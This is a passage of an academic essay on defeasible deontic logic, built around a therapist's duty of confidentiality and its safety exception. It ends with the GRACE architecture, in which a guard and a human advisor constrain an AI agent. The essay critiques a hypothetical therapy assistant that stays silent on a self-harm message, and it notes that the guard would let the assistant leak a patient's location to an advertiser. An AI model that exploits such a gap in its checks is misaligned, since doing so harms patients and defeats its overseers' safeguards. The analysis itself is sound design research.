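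Van der Torre and Tan allow strengthening unless the code contains a more specific obligation that conflicts with the result. The duty of silence then covers left-handed clients automatically, and only a rule about threats can remove it for clients who make threats. The drawback is the amount of computation, because their definition of a valid inference requires checking the different orders in which someone could consider the rules, and ten rules have 3,628,800 orders.

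### New facts and new norms

A new fact and a new permissive norm can each remove the therapist's duty, as the table shows.

| Norms in the code | Facts | Duty of silence? |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality rule | Conf | yes |
| Confidentiality rule | Conf, Threat | yes |
| Confidentiality rule and safety exception | Conf | yes |
| Confidentiality rule and safety exception | Conf, Threat | no |

Usually the code already contains the exception, and the therapist then learns of a threat. But a profession might also have no safety exception when a client makes a threat, and adopt one the next day. In that case, the code changes while the facts about the client stay the same.

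In both cases, it matters whether the facts changed or somebody learned more about them. If the client makes his first threat on Wednesday, the therapist had a duty not to disclose on Tuesday and lost it on Wednesday. If he had already made a threat that she misheard, she never had the duty she thought she had. Bayón (2002), in *Why Is Legal Reasoning Defeasible?*, makes a related distinction. New evidence can make a previously justified belief unjustified, but what someone is actually liable for depends on what happened, not on what anyone knows or can prove. So when a program withdraws O¬Disclose, the duty may have ended or the earlier conclusion may have been wrong, and a therapist who has to account for her conduct will want to know which.

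Likewise, a therapist can discover an exception that was in her code all along. Bayón adds that ignorance of the rules leads to ignorance of the facts, because people tend not to notice circumstances they don't know are relevant. For example, a trainee who has never heard of the safety exception may not write the threat down.

Sometimes a reasoner withdraws a conclusion without adding a premise, after analysing the existing premises further and learning more about what they contain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* distinguishes this from ordinary nonmonotonicity. For example, the therapist might reread last week's notes and realise that a remark she took for a joke was a threat.

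### Writing the exception into the rule

The main objection to nonmonotonic logic is that the confidentiality rule was badly written. If threats are an exception, the rule should mention them:

- Conf ∧ ¬Threat → O¬Disclose
- Threat → P Disclose

Classical logic can handle these rules. If the client confided and there is no threat, the therapist has a duty to stay silent. If there is a threat, she may disclose. No case yields both conclusions, so no contradiction arises and no conclusion has to be withdrawn.

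But this version yields no duty of silence until someone has established that there is no threat. If the notes on an ordinary client record that he spoke in confidence and don't mention threats, it follows only that either he is a threat or the therapist must keep quiet. She can't conclude from this that she must keep quiet when a journalist calls. Rem Edwards's version of the rule has five exceptions, so she would have to prove for every client that none of the five applies.

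In practice, people assume that there is no threat unless they have some sign of one. The closed-world assumption turns this habit into a general rule, which says that if the reasoner cannot prove a basic statement, it counts as false. For the therapist, it works like this:

1. The only fact is *Conf*, so *Threat* is not provable.
2. The closed-world assumption adds ¬Threat.
3. The rewritten rule yields O¬Disclose.
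4. The client makes a threat, and *Threat* joins the facts.
5. *Threat* is now provable, so the assumption no longer adds ¬Threat.
6. O¬Disclose no longer follows.

The rules are still classical conditionals, but the reasoning as a whole is nonmonotonic because a new fact has removed a conclusion. The assumption restores the duty only by relying on the absence of a fact, and that fact can always be added later. Mott's *Default non-monotonic logic* reviews four logics that also rely on a failure to prove something, including Raymond Reiter's default logic and John McCarthy's circumscription. Logic programming languages have their own version, called negation as failure.

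The closed-world assumption is reasonable for a railway timetable because the railway lists all its trains, so if the timetable shows no train at 3:15, there isn't one. A therapist's notes aren't complete in this way, especially if clients hide violent thoughts because they know about the safety exception.

The assumption also fails when at least one of two statements is known to be true but neither can be proved. Suppose an anonymous threatening note must have come from one of two clients, but the therapist can't tell which. She knows Threat₁ ∨ Threat₂ but can prove neither Threat₁ nor Threat₂, so the assumption adds ¬Threat₁ and ¬Threat₂, which together contradict what she knows.

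A more careful method starts with a set K of default assumptions. In Maranhão's account, which follows David Makinson, a conclusion holds if it follows from the premises combined with each maximal subset of K that is consistent with them. Suppose K contains ¬Threat₁ and ¬Threat₂. After the note arrives, the therapist can consistently keep either assumption but not both. If she keeps ¬Threat₁, she owes silence to the first client, and if she keeps ¬Threat₂, she owes it to the second. In both cases she owes silence to at least one of them, so only this weaker conclusion holds. That seems right, though it doesn't tell her which client is a threat.

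### A rule for the judge

Bayón doubts that any of this calls for a new logic. He considers a law that makes people liable for damage they knowingly cause, unless they acted under duress or in self-defence. The claimant has to prove that the defendant knowingly caused the damage, and the defendant has to prove duress or self-defence. If only the claimant succeeds, the judge finds for the claimant, although nobody has shown that there was no duress or self-defence. This looks nonmonotonic, because one more proven fact would have reversed the judgment.

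For Bayón, this confuses two rules. One states when people are liable, and the other tells the judge what to do with the evidence: grant the claim if the claimant has proved her part and the defendant has not proved an exception. The judge applies the second rule by ordinary deduction. The therapist could have a similar rule:

Known(Conf) ∧ ¬Known(Threat) → O¬Disclose

This works well in court because the judge can check the record to see what each side has proved. A program for the therapist would have to derive ¬Known(Threat) by searching its facts and finding no threat. This again uses the closed-world assumption, but applies it to the program's own records, where it is much safer.

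The new rule also makes the duty depend on what the therapist knows. This fits HIPAA's good-faith test but not *Tarasoff*, which also covers dangers the therapist should have noticed.

Outside court, Bayón treats "there is no threat" as an unstated premise. When the client makes a threat, the therapist replaces this premise with its opposite. Her logic can stay classical because she has not kept all her old premises. Defenders of nonmonotonic logic reply that this begs the question, since it attributes to her a premise she never stated merely to make her argument deductive. Bayón answers that they still have to explain what is wrong with this description, which is the more familiar one. On either view, a program can't rely on intuition and needs a definite procedure for when to assume that there is no threat and when to stop. Bayón agrees that a systematic account of this would be valuable.

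There is also a practical argument for keeping the exception separate. Bayón reports that Henry Prakken wants formal rules to follow the structure of the legal text, which often puts general rules and exceptions in different places. Following that structure makes the encoding easier to check and change. For example, a profession might have separate confidentiality rules for individual sessions, group sessions and supervision. Adding an exception for court orders would then take one new rule if exceptions are separate, or three edits if they are built into the rules. Bayón points out that the encoder must also record which rule takes precedence, and can't do that one rule at a time. That reduces the advantage but probably doesn't remove it.

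### Whether the list of exceptions can be complete

So far the rule has had one known exception, which is enough to make the reasoning nonmonotonic. Writing exceptions into the rule is even harder if the list of them is incomplete, because people can't add conditions they haven't thought of.

In *Hart's Critics on Defeasible Concepts and Ascriptivism*, Loui (1995) writes that an early paper by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart contains perhaps the first clear statement of defeasibility, though critics attacked the paper and Hart later disowned it. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart imagined a person who has promised to visit a friend but would have to neglect someone dangerously ill to do so. Hart thought that such exceptions can't be listed exhaustively, but that "a rule that ends with the word 'unless …' is still a rule," so people still have a duty to keep their promises.

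Bayón describes two ways in which a rule can have exceptions that nobody wrote down. First, the rule may cover cases that its purpose doesn't. For example, a client might mention in a session that the clinic's fire exit is blocked, and keeping that confidential wouldn't protect his privacy. Second, a principle that the drafters didn't consider may outweigh the rule's purpose. If a code had no safety exception, the therapist would have to find one in this second way.

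Holton (2010), in *The Exception Proves the Rule*, asks how to complete Hart's "unless". A full list of exceptions is impossible if Hart is right. "Unless there is a reason not to" covers everything but is trivial. Holton's solution is a clause he calls "That's it", which for the therapist gives this argument:

1. The client told her this in confidence.
2. If a client told her something in confidence, and that's it, she may not disclose it.
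3. That's it.
4. So she may not disclose it.

"That's it" means that no argument from further facts and a true moral rule supersedes this one. One argument supersedes another if its facts include all of the other's facts and more, and it reaches an incompatible verdict. Adding a threat gives us an argument that supersedes the one above, provided that we apply the safety exception to *Conf* and *Threat* together. We need both because a threat alone doesn't imply that the client spoke in confidence. A further fact, such as that the police have already taken the woman somewhere safe, might give us an argument that supersedes the new one.

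This could go on forever, but Holton thinks it does no harm. We can imagine facts that would supersede any argument, but those facts may not be true. If the client has made no threat and nothing else is unusual, "That's it" is true and the therapist has her duty. The logic stays classical because a threat makes premise 3 false.

John Horty had objected to a similar proposal because nobody could verify that the open-ended exceptions are absent, and he preferred Reiter's default logic. Holton concedes that his rules aren't a decision procedure. He thinks judges and others use them mainly to check a first reaction and to justify a decision afterwards. That may well be true of judges, but a machine-readable rule has to produce an answer, so Horty's objection seems decisive here. A program could only assume that "That's it" is true until it found a superseding rule and facts, so its reasoning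 would be nonmonotonic after all.

### If reasons themselves change with the case

Moral particularists go further than Hart and are suspicious of moral principles in general. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* traces the view mainly to how common exceptions are, including exceptions to exceptions. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy bases his version on holism about reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) explains holism as the view that a consideration that is a reason for an action in one case may be no reason in another, or a reason against it. For example, the fact that a remark is funny can be a reason to make it at a party and a reason not to make it at a funeral.

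If Dancy is right, an exception can cancel or reverse a reason for confidentiality as well as outweigh it, and no ranking of fixed reasons would represent that. Suppose the client describes his plan in confidence so that the therapist can't stop him. A follower of W. D. Ross could say that the fact that he spoke in confidence still counts against disclosure but is outweighed. A particularist could say that it doesn't count against disclosure, or even that it is a further reason to call the police.

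Holton accepts some of this but thinks it is too strong to claim that every moral rule has exceptions. The evidence is that philosophers have found exceptions to the rules proposed so far, which doesn't prove that no exceptionless rule exists. He prefers to say that we shouldn't build a moral theory that assumes exceptionless rules exist.

Bayón objects that a decision looks arbitrary if the reason that justifies it applies to no other case. If the therapist warns the woman because the client has threatened to kill her, the same reason should apply to any other client in the same position. He also argues that legal systems can choose to treat some rules as having no unstated exceptions, for the sake of predictability. If every legal rule had exceptions that no one could specify, and no legal standard determined when they applied, the law would leave every case undecided.

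This is a good reply for written codes. The people who adopt one can decide that only listed exceptions count, and a program can then work with a complete list. But the program would give wrong answers in cases the list gets wrong. Even a complete list doesn't prove that none of its exceptions applies to the client, so the program still needs an assumption about what it doesn't know.

### Alchourrón's alternative

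Carlos Alchourrón thought that nonmonotonic logics hide a change of rules inside the notion of consequence. On his view, the therapist's original two rules give inconsistent instructions for a client who confides and makes a threat. Someone has to decide which rule to change, and if that person favours safety, the result is a new code:

- **Old code:** Conf → O¬Disclose, and Threat → P Disclose
- **New code:** Conf ∧ ¬Threat → O¬Disclose, and Threat → P Disclose

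Each code obeys classical logic. The conclusion O¬Disclose disappears because it followed from the old code and doesn't follow from the new one.

His reason was partly about who is responsible for the choice. As a legal positivist, he wanted to separate describing the law from changing it. Maranhão explains that, for Alchourrón, an interpreter who gives one norm precedence over another has made their own evaluation, and a nonmonotonic logic makes it look as if the conclusion simply followed from the law. This worry is reasonable for a profession's code. If a program reports that disclosure is permitted, the therapist should be able to see whether the profession or a programmer made that choice.

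Alchourrón also had an argument about "if". Write Conf > O¬Disclose for some kind of conditional that exceptions can defeat:

1. Suppose modus ponens holds for >, so that from *Conf* and Conf > O¬Disclose we may infer O¬Disclose.
2. Then Conf > O¬Disclose implies the ordinary conditional Conf → O¬Disclose.
3. Strengthening the ordinary conditional gives Conf ∧ Threat → O¬Disclose.
4. So a threat can never remove the duty.

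A conditional that allows exceptions therefore can't satisfy modus ponens. Alchourrón at first thought that anything without modus ponens shouldn't be called a conditional, but Makinson persuaded him otherwise. Alchourrón came to read "if he spoke in confidence, keep quiet" as stating a contributory condition, which is sufficient only together with unstated assumptions. In his notation, a > b means that f(a) strictly implies b, where f(a) is a combined with those assumptions. In the therapist example, f(Conf) is Conf ∧ ¬Threat.

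Makinson, who had helped Alchourrón found the theory of belief revision, was not persuaded that this avoids nonmonotonic logic. Revising one's assumptions and then reasoning classically itself defines a nonmonotonic consequence relation. As Maranhão sets out, b follows classically from the assumptions K, revised to accommodate a, exactly when a |~ b on the default assumptions K. Ronald Loui attributed Alchourrón's attack to his fondness for revision. Aleksander Peczenik objected that the theory of revision doesn't account for how lawyers weigh reasons against one another.

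Makinson seems to be right about the mathematics, and Maranhão agrees that Alchourrón's objection was philosophical. Maranhão proposes an operation called refinement, which revises the whole code instead of the assumptions behind each conditional. To refine the confidentiality rule by the condition *Threat*, we give up the rule only for clients who make threats, so we keep as much of it as the exception allows.

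Revision fits a new norm better than a new fact. When a profession adopts the safety exception, it changes its code, and a record of what changed and why is useful. A therapist who hears a threat only has to apply the existing code. The revised rule, Conf ∧ ¬Threat → O¬Disclose, also leaves open what she should do while she doesn't know whether *Threat* is true. Maranhão discusses a similar case, in which a judge knows that self-defence is an exception, has no information about whether it occurred, and presumes that it didn't. He regards this as a problem about applying the general rule, not about stating it. A program for therapists has to apply the rule, so it needs a presumption too.

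### The safety exception as a default

Reiter's default logic, which dates from 1980, makes the presumption part of a rule of inference. A default has a prerequisite, a justification and a conclusion. The reasoner may draw the conclusion if it has proved the prerequisite and can't prove that the justification is false. The confidentiality rule becomes:

Conf : ¬Threat / O¬Disclose

The prerequisite is *Conf*, the justification is ¬Threat and the conclusion is O¬Disclose. As with the blocking list in the tefillin example, the therapist doesn't have to prove that the client is harmless.

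It might seem natural to leave the safety exception as the classical conditional Threat → P Disclose, but this brings back an earlier problem. With only *Conf* as a fact, the default yields O¬Disclose. By the textbook definition, that contradicts P Disclose, so classical logic runs the conditional backwards and concludes ¬Threat. The program has again inferred that the client is harmless from the therapist's duty to him. A second default avoids this, because nobody can run a default backwards:

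Threat : P Disclose / P Disclose

A set of conclusions that we reach by applying as many defaults as possible while respecting their justifications is called an extension. The two defaults give these extensions:

| Facts | Defaults that apply | Conclusion about disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Conf | confidentiality | O¬Disclose |
| Threat | safety | P Disclose |
| Conf, Threat | safety | P Disclose |

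When both facts hold, the confidentiality default doesn't apply, because its justification is false. This avoids a contradiction, but only because the drafter wrote ¬Threat into the default by hand. A drafter who wants to keep the exception separate can make the justification the same as the conclusion, Conf : O¬Disclose / O¬Disclose. Either default can then apply first and block the other, so there are two extensions, one with the duty and one with the permission. Assigning priorities to the defaults can select one of them.

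Exceptions can also form a circle. Suppose confidentiality yields to safety, safety yields to court orders, and court orders yield to confidentiality. If all three rules otherwise apply and each is a default that gives way to the next, Reiter's original logic gives no extension, because whichever rule we start with, another one overturns the result. Piazza and Sabatini use Witold Łukaszewicz's modified definition, which gives three extensions for three defaults of this form, one for each rule. A drafter might prefer the version that gives no extension, since a circle of exceptions is probably a mistake that someone should fix.

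In Piazza and Sabatini's system, a credulous reasoner accepts a conclusion if it holds in at least one extension. Adding a fact can remove one of its conclusions, but adding a default, obligation or permission never does. If a profession adopts a safety exception and the programmer only adds it as a permission, the credulous reasoner still derives the old duty of silence. To remove the duty, the programmer has to change the confidentiality rule so that *Threat* blocks it. In the logic with obligations and exceptions described earlier, by contrast, adding a permissive norm is enough to remove the duty.

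### What can replace monotonicity

A reasoner that gives up monotonicity needs some other principle, or any new fact could remove any conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on nonmonotonic logic lists cautious monotony among the most central candidates:

If Γ |~ φ and Γ |~ ψ, then Γ, φ |~ ψ

Here Γ is a set of premises. Under this principle, adding one of the reasoner's conclusions to Γ should not remove the others. The principle still allows a threat to cancel the therapist's duty, because nobody concludes from *Conf* that there is a threat. But if the program concludes from the file that she must keep quiet and that the client's remark was a joke, adding the second conclusion to the file shouldn't cancel the first.

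Programs store intermediate results all the time, so this is a useful property to have. Reiter's default logic lacks it. Suppose a clinic treats remarks made in confidence as jokes unless something suggests otherwise, but errs on the side of caution once it is a given that a remark is either a joke or a plan:

- Conf : Joke / Joke
- Joke ∨ Plan : ¬Joke / ¬Joke

With *Conf* as the only fact, the first default yields *Joke*, from which *Joke ∨ Plan* follows. The second default can't apply because its justification, ¬Joke, is already false. If the program then saves *Joke ∨ Plan* as a fact, the second default can apply first, which gives ¬Joke and therefore *Plan*. There are now two extensions, and a reasoner that accepts only what they share no longer concludes that the remark was a joke. The answer changed because the program saved one of its own conclusions, even though it received no new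 information about the client.

Piazza and Sabatini show that their system keeps weak versions of cautious monotony and its companion, cumulative transitivity, for credulous reasoning. In its full form, cumulative transitivity means that if Γ |~ φ and Γ, φ |~ ψ, then Γ |~ ψ. Saving a conclusion should therefore never allow the reasoner to draw new ones. Reasoners that satisfy both principles in full can store their conclusions without changing their answers.

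A stronger principle, rational monotony, protects a conclusion from any new fact that the reasoner had not ruled out:

If Γ |~ ψ, and it is not the case that Γ |~ ¬φ, then Γ, φ |~ ψ

Rational monotony is too strong for the therapist's defaults. Given *Conf*, they support the duty of silence as long as no threat can be proved, but they don't support the conclusion ¬Threat. Rational monotony would therefore preserve the duty even after the client threatens to kill someone. Under the closed-world assumption, the program does conclude ¬Threat, so a threat contradicts that conclusion and rational monotony no longer requires the program to preserve the duty. To satisfy rational monotony and still respect the exception, a program would have to conclude that every client is harmless until it has evidence to the contrary, which a therapist might not want on record.

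## How priorities decide between a duty and its exception

When the confidentiality rule and the safety exception are defaults that can block each other, a priority can settle which one prevails. But someone has to supply that priority, and the program will apply it even if it is a bad one.

### Where a ranking comes from

Lawyers have long relied on three principles, which *Revision of Defeasible Logic Preferences* (2012) defines roughly like this:

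- **Higher authority** (*lex superior*): the norm from the higher source prevails, as federal law does over state law.
- **Later date** (*lex posterior*): the newer norm prevails over the older one.
- **Greater specificity** (*lex specialis*): a norm for a limited set of circumstances prevails over a more general one.

The paper also describes how an army decided a case where two norms, Law 91 and Article 51, conflicted. Nobody disputed the facts, the norms or their interpretation, so the army only had to decide which norm took priority. It chose the one from the higher authority.

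These principles need information that a program may not have. For example, *Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring* (2025) discusses a general norm that should give way to a more specific one when the food is asparagus. Nobody knows who issued the two norms or when, so only specificity can rank them.

The principles can also conflict. Suppose a professional association permits therapists to disclose serious threats, and a clinic under its authority later forbids them to disclose threats made in group therapy. Authority favours the permission, while date and specificity favour the ban. The encoder then needs to rank the principles. In Bulygin's hunting story, authority comes first, which is why the Minister's later ban has no effect on Saturdays.

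A drafter can rank the rules explicitly. Yu and Lu attach each norm to a principle, such as protecting life or protecting property, and rank the principles. This saves work because deciding once that life outranks privacy settles every conflict between norms based on those two principles. Designers may add their own preferences only for conflicts that the principles don't settle.

When an argument uses several norms, a system also needs a rule for which ones to compare. For example, one norm might classify the client's remark as a serious threat, and the safety exception then permits disclosure. Yu and Lu prefer the last-link principle, which compares only the final norm on each side, here the safety exception and the confidentiality rule. The alternative, the weakest-link principle, also includes the classifying norm. If that norm rests on a minor principle, the argument for disclosure could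 lose even though everyone agrees that safety outranks confidentiality.

### When specificity does not decide

One rule is more specific than another if its conditions imply the other rule's conditions, but not the reverse. Penguins are birds, so a rule about penguins is more specific than a rule about birds.

Specificity does not rank the therapist's two rules, because neither *Conf* nor *Threat* implies the other. A client can confide without threatening anyone, and he can make a threat without confiding it, for example by shouting it across a car park.

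A drafter could change this by writing the exception as Conf ∧ Threat ⇒ P Disclose, which is more specific than the confidentiality rule. But the clinic's ban on disclosing threats made in group therapy is more specific still, so if specificity alone set the priorities, the therapist would have to stay quiet about a planned killing that a client announced in a group. A narrow rule is often a sign that the drafter had the case in mind, but it doesn't show how much is at stake.

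*A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts* (2024) argues that a specific norm sometimes seems to override a general one when the two don't conflict. Suppose someone tells you that you must cook on Monday and that helping to cook in the morning is optional. These norms are compatible because helping is only one way of cooking, so a duty to cook doesn't imply a duty to help. When norms do conflict, the calculus gives priority to the later one. If you hear that cooking on Monday is optional and then that you must help in the morning, you must help.

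The therapist's conflict is real because telling the police is one way of disclosing, so a duty not to disclose implies a duty not to tell the police. If adoption dates set the priority here too, her freedom to call the police would depend on which rule the profession had adopted last. If it had adopted both at once, the conflict would remain unresolved.

### Attacking a conclusion and attacking a rule's application

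Ranking matters when two rules support incompatible conclusions. The philosopher John Pollock noticed that a reason can also fail without any stronger reason on the other side. Nair and Horty (2014), in *The Logic of Reasons*, illustrate this with an example in which Eric tells you that Tweety is a bird. If someone more reliable tells you that Tweety is not a bird, this rebuts Eric's claim. If Rachel instead tells you that Eric can't tell birds from other things, this undercuts his claim. You can no longer rely on Eric's word, but you have no reason to think that Tweety isn't a bird.

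A code of ethics can state an exception to the duty of silence in two ways. "The therapist may disclose" contradicts the conclusion of the confidentiality rule, so it has to outrank that rule. "The duty does not apply" only stops the rule from operating. Consent seems to work in the second way, because a client who lets the therapist talk to his doctor removes a reason for her to stay silent without giving her a reason to speak.

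Undercutters can themselves fail. If Susan tells you that Rachel is unreliable, Eric's word counts again. If the client agreed to disclosure only because his employer threatened to fire him, his consent may not count, and the duty of silence would then apply again.

Yu and Lu allow only rebuttals. The usual formal treatment lets an undercutter, an argument that a norm doesn't apply, succeed whatever its rank. Yu and Lu argue that in law, anyone who makes such an argument has to give a reason. They would replace the undercutter with a norm that has the same condition and the opposite conclusion and rests on a higher-ranked principle.

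The demand for a reason is fair, but the replacement turns a clause that only switched off the duty not to disclose into an explicit permission to disclose, because in their logic the opposite of O¬Disclose is equivalent to P Disclose. A clinic's later ban on disclosure would contradict that permission.

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz proposed that some reasons are exclusionary, meaning that they keep other reasons out of a decision. For example, a clinic might tell a therapist to ignore her own convenience when deciding whether to break a confidence, though her convenience might still be a good reason in other decisions. Exclusionary reasons are harder to classify. Horty's paper *Reasons as Defaults* (2007) treats them together with undercutting, while Adams's *In defense of exclusionary reasons* contrasts the two.

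### Reasons as prioritized defaults

Horty's account of reasons adds a ranking to Reiter's defaults. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (Baum, Dargasz and colleagues, 2024) uses a version of this account for a learning agent. In that version, a theory consists of a set of facts W, a set D of defaults of the form X → Y, and a ranking <, where δ < δ′ means that δ′ has priority over δ. If X is true, it is a reason for Y.

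A scenario is any selection of defaults from D. Relative to a scenario, a default is:

- **triggered** if the facts and the scenario's conclusions imply its premise
- **conflicted** if the facts and the scenario's conclusions imply the negation of its conclusion
- **defeated** if there is a triggered default of higher priority whose conclusion, with the facts, implies the negation of its own
- **binding** if it is triggered and neither conflicted nor defeated

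A scenario is proper if it contains exactly the defaults that are binding relative to it. Proper scenarios are the selections an ideal reasoner could make.

In the therapist example, the facts are *Conf*, *Threat* and that she can't both keep quiet and disclose. Default c is Conf → Silent, and default s is Threat → Disclose. Their conclusions are actions, and the duties come from the proper scenarios, so the exception represented here requires disclosure. The table shows which defaults are binding relative to each scenario.

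| Scenario | Binding if s outranks c | Binding if they are unranked |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | s | c and s |
| c only | none | c |
| s only | s | s |
| Both | none | none |

Only the scenario containing s matches its own binding defaults under the ranking, so the therapist must disclose. Without the ranking, there are two proper scenarios, one for silence and one for disclosure.

Nair and Horty find it implausible to rule out such ties by assuming that one of any two reasons always has priority. Some reasons seem impossible to compare, as with Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the Free French and caring for his mother. Others are equal. If you have promised each of two identical twins a private dinner tonight, neither promise has priority over the other.

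Horty (2012) develops two logics for such conflicts. On the conflict account, the therapist has both duties, while on the disjunctive account she has a duty only to do one or the other. Baum and colleagues adopt the disjunctive account, and their agent picks one of the proper scenarios at random.

### A therapy assistant that learns to report

*Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026) builds Horty's account into an architecture for AI agents. A moral module applies the ranked defaults to work out which kinds of action are permissible. A decision module, which contains the original agent, chooses a concrete action that serves the agent's goals. A guard then blocks the action if it isn't of a permissible kind. A moral advisor outside the system, such as a human overseer or a committee, can criticise what the agent did and give a reason.

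Their example is a hypothetical therapy assistant based on a language model. It starts with two rules:

- **δ₁:** if data are private, protect them.
- **δ₂:** if the patient expresses a wish, follow it.

The second has priority, so δ₁ < δ₂.

A depressed patient writes "I'm going to the park and will hurt myself." The message reveals where he will be, which is private, so it triggers δ₁. It contains no request, so δ₂ is not triggered. The only permissible kind of action is protecting his location. The assistant can't usefully alert the emergency services without revealing it, so it does nothing, and the patient gets no help even though every component has worked as designed. The guard approves because no data have leaked.

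The advisor objects that the assistant should have reported the harm because it was foreseeable. The moral module has no such rule, so it adds one:

- **δ₃:** if harm is foreseeable, report it.

The module also ranks the new rule above every rule triggered in the criticised case. Only δ₁ was triggered, so the module adds δ₁ < δ₃. From now on, a similar message leads to a report.

Then the patient sends the message again and asks the assistant not to intervene. This triggers all three rules. Reporting conflicts with protecting his location, and the reporting rule, δ₃, takes priority. But reporting also conflicts with following his wish, and no one has ranked δ₂ against δ₃. The moral module therefore gives the decision module two permissible options, reporting the danger or respecting the request. The decision module's choice may depend on how likely the patient is to hurt himself, whether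 an intervention would succeed and which option serves the module's own goal. If it proposes reporting by phone, the guard can still reject the call, for instance because the number isn't an emergency number.

### Is a tie a permission?

The assistant may do either because two duties conflict and its theory gives neither priority. No norm in the theory grants a permission. Defeasible deontic logic can likewise derive a weak permission from a tie between rules. Such a permission differs from the one in a professional code that lets a therapist disclose.

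When a legislature expressly leaves the choice to therapists, a clinic's later ban doesn't take it away. The assistant's freedom has no such protection, because a single correction that ranks δ₂ against δ₃ would end it. Even while the two are tied, on the disjunctive account the assistant must either report or respect the request.

A tie can mean that two reasons are equally strong, that they can't be compared, or that nobody has compared them yet. The assistant's tie is the last kind. If a program reports "both permitted" in all three cases, users can't tell when the reasons haven't been compared, which is when the program should probably ask someone.

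It also matters who breaks the tie. Letting a therapist decide makes sense if she is trained to judge these cases and can answer for her choice. In this architecture, the decision module breaks the tie, even though the rest of the system exists to constrain it. Jahn and colleagues want to keep an agent's goals separate from its moral reasoning, but when moral reasons tie, the agent's goals can decide the outcome. That seems a poor default when a patient may be about to hurt himself, though it is arguably better than picking at random, since the decision module can at least take the risk into account.

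The tie also has the effect that the permissible options in the example don't include protecting the patient's location. Under Horty's definitions, δ₃ defeats δ₁ whenever δ₃ is triggered, even in the scenario where the assistant respects the request and reports nothing. The guard only checks that an action belongs to some permissible kind, so an assistant that refrained from intervening and passed the patient's location to an advertiser would satisfy the rules as given. Most people would expect the duty to protect the location to return once the assistant decides not to report.

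### What one correction should teach

After the correction in the first conversation, the agent ranks reporting above data protection in every later conversation. Dargasz's thesis *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) presents such context-independent ranking as an advantage. An agent that always ranks the same reasons the same way will treat morally similar cases alike, and irrelevant details won't change what it does.

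But irrelevant details can change what it learns. Suppose the patient had also asked the assistant in his first message not to use his surname. That harmless request would have triggered δ₂, and the correction would have ranked δ₃ above δ₂ as well. Because of that ranking, the assistant would have had to report the patient when he later asked it not to intervene, even though the surname request has no bearing on the hard question of his autonomy.

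The correction may also apply too broadly. A patient mentions that he plans to drink too much at a wedding and expects to feel terrible the next day. If that counts as foreseeable harm, the assistant has to report it, because reporting now outranks privacy. A sensible advisor would object that the assistant should have kept the remark private. The module would then rank δ₁ above every rule triggered in this case, including δ₃.

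Each rule now outranks the other, so strictly speaking the priorities no longer form a ranking. If a program applied Horty's definitions anyway, each rule would defeat the other and neither would bind, so the assistant would have no duty either to report a suicide plan or to keep it private. Baum and colleagues leave inconsistent feedback to future work. For a first implementation, they plan to generate feedback from a consistent set of rules written by hand.

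In this example, though, the advisor was right both times. The corrections clash only because the module stores them as a ranking of two very general rules. The advisor could avoid the clash by giving a narrower reason, for instance that the remark was private and the harm trivial. The architecture allows reasons that combine conditions, so the module could add this one as a separate rule, creating an exception to the exception. This works only if the advisor phrases the objection carefully.

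Sometimes no single ranking of the general rules is right for every case. Under the General Medical Council's guidance, a capable adult's refusal usually stands if he is the only person at risk, but it may not if he threatens someone else. δ₂ must outrank δ₃ in the first case, and the reverse may hold in the second. Dargasz notes that intuitions about whether to save a drowning person or avoid pushing someone else off a bridge depend on how likely and how severe each harm is.

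### Fixed numbers instead of exceptions

One could also do without rules about threats altogether. Drechsler and Plump (2026), in *Formal Raising*, give each value a number and let the exceptions emerge from the comparison. Their illustrative list includes:

| Value | Priority |
|---|---|
| Protection of life | 100 |
| Avoiding serious harm | 90 |
| Respect for autonomy | 70 |
| Truthfulness | 50 |
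| Privacy | 40 |
| Keeping commitments | 30 |

For each possible action, the program records whether it violates each value, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. To compare two actions, the program counts each one's violations at each priority level, starting with the highest. It prefers the action with fewer violations at the first level where the counts differ. A value can also be a hard constraint, which the program will violate only if every available action violates some hard constraint. Kottow's absolute duty of confidentiality would be a hard constraint on privacy.

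In one example, keeping information confidential will lead to serious harm and disclosing it will prevent the harm. The actions differ at level 90, so disclosure takes priority even though nobody has written a safety exception. The program can still report that disclosure violated privacy. This fits the view that an outweighed duty still has moral significance better than an exception that stops the rule from applying.

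The numbers only give an order. Replacing 90 with 41 would change nothing in this example, because 41 is still above 40.

This ranking is less precise than it looks, because the decision depends mostly on how someone defines "serious harm." If the program classifies a sprained ankle as serious harm, preventing one justifies disclosing anything private; otherwise, the ankle has no weight at that level. Unlikely harms raise the same problem, because the program must treat a one in a thousand chance that a client will attack someone as either a violation or not. If it counts as a violation, a therapist with a thousand such clients would have to break a thousand confidences to prevent, on average, one attack. If it doesn't, she must ignore the risk even when a brief phone call would remove it.

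The same yes-or-no test applies to privacy. Telling the police about the threat violates privacy once, and so does handing them the client's entire file. If both prevent the attack and violate nothing else, the program rates them equally good and reports that its values rank neither above the other. A therapist is supposed to reveal only what is necessary, so a usable version would need more detailed privacy properties. Drechsler and Plump do at least report such ties, so that a person can decide or add another value.

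Fixed priorities also prevent lesser reasons from adding up. Nair and Horty give the example of Max, who would skip an inconvenient wedding if only one of his two favourite aunts were going, but would go to see both. A ranking alone can't explain this, because the inconvenience outranks each aunt separately. One could add seeing both aunts together as a further reason and rank it higher, but it is hard to believe this reason is unrelated to the other two. Reasons don't always add up, however. Two symptoms may each suggest a disease that calls for a certain drug, but together suggest a third disease for which the drug is wrong.

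Reporting might violate the autonomy and privacy of the patient who asked the assistant not to intervene, and break an earlier promise to keep quiet. In *Formal Raising*, a single violation at level 90 or 100 outweighs these three together, so the assistant must report. Under Jahn and colleagues' rules, the assistant may report or not.

Drechsler and Plump accept that thresholds, uncertainty and context-dependent priorities may be needed. An obvious way to include uncertainty is to treat the numbers as weights. If disclosure certainly does harm with a weight of 40 and would certainly prevent a harm with a weight of 90, the therapist should disclose when the probability of the second harm is above 40/90, or about 44 percent. If the same numbers only rank the priorities, the therapist should disclose at any probability that counts as a violation.

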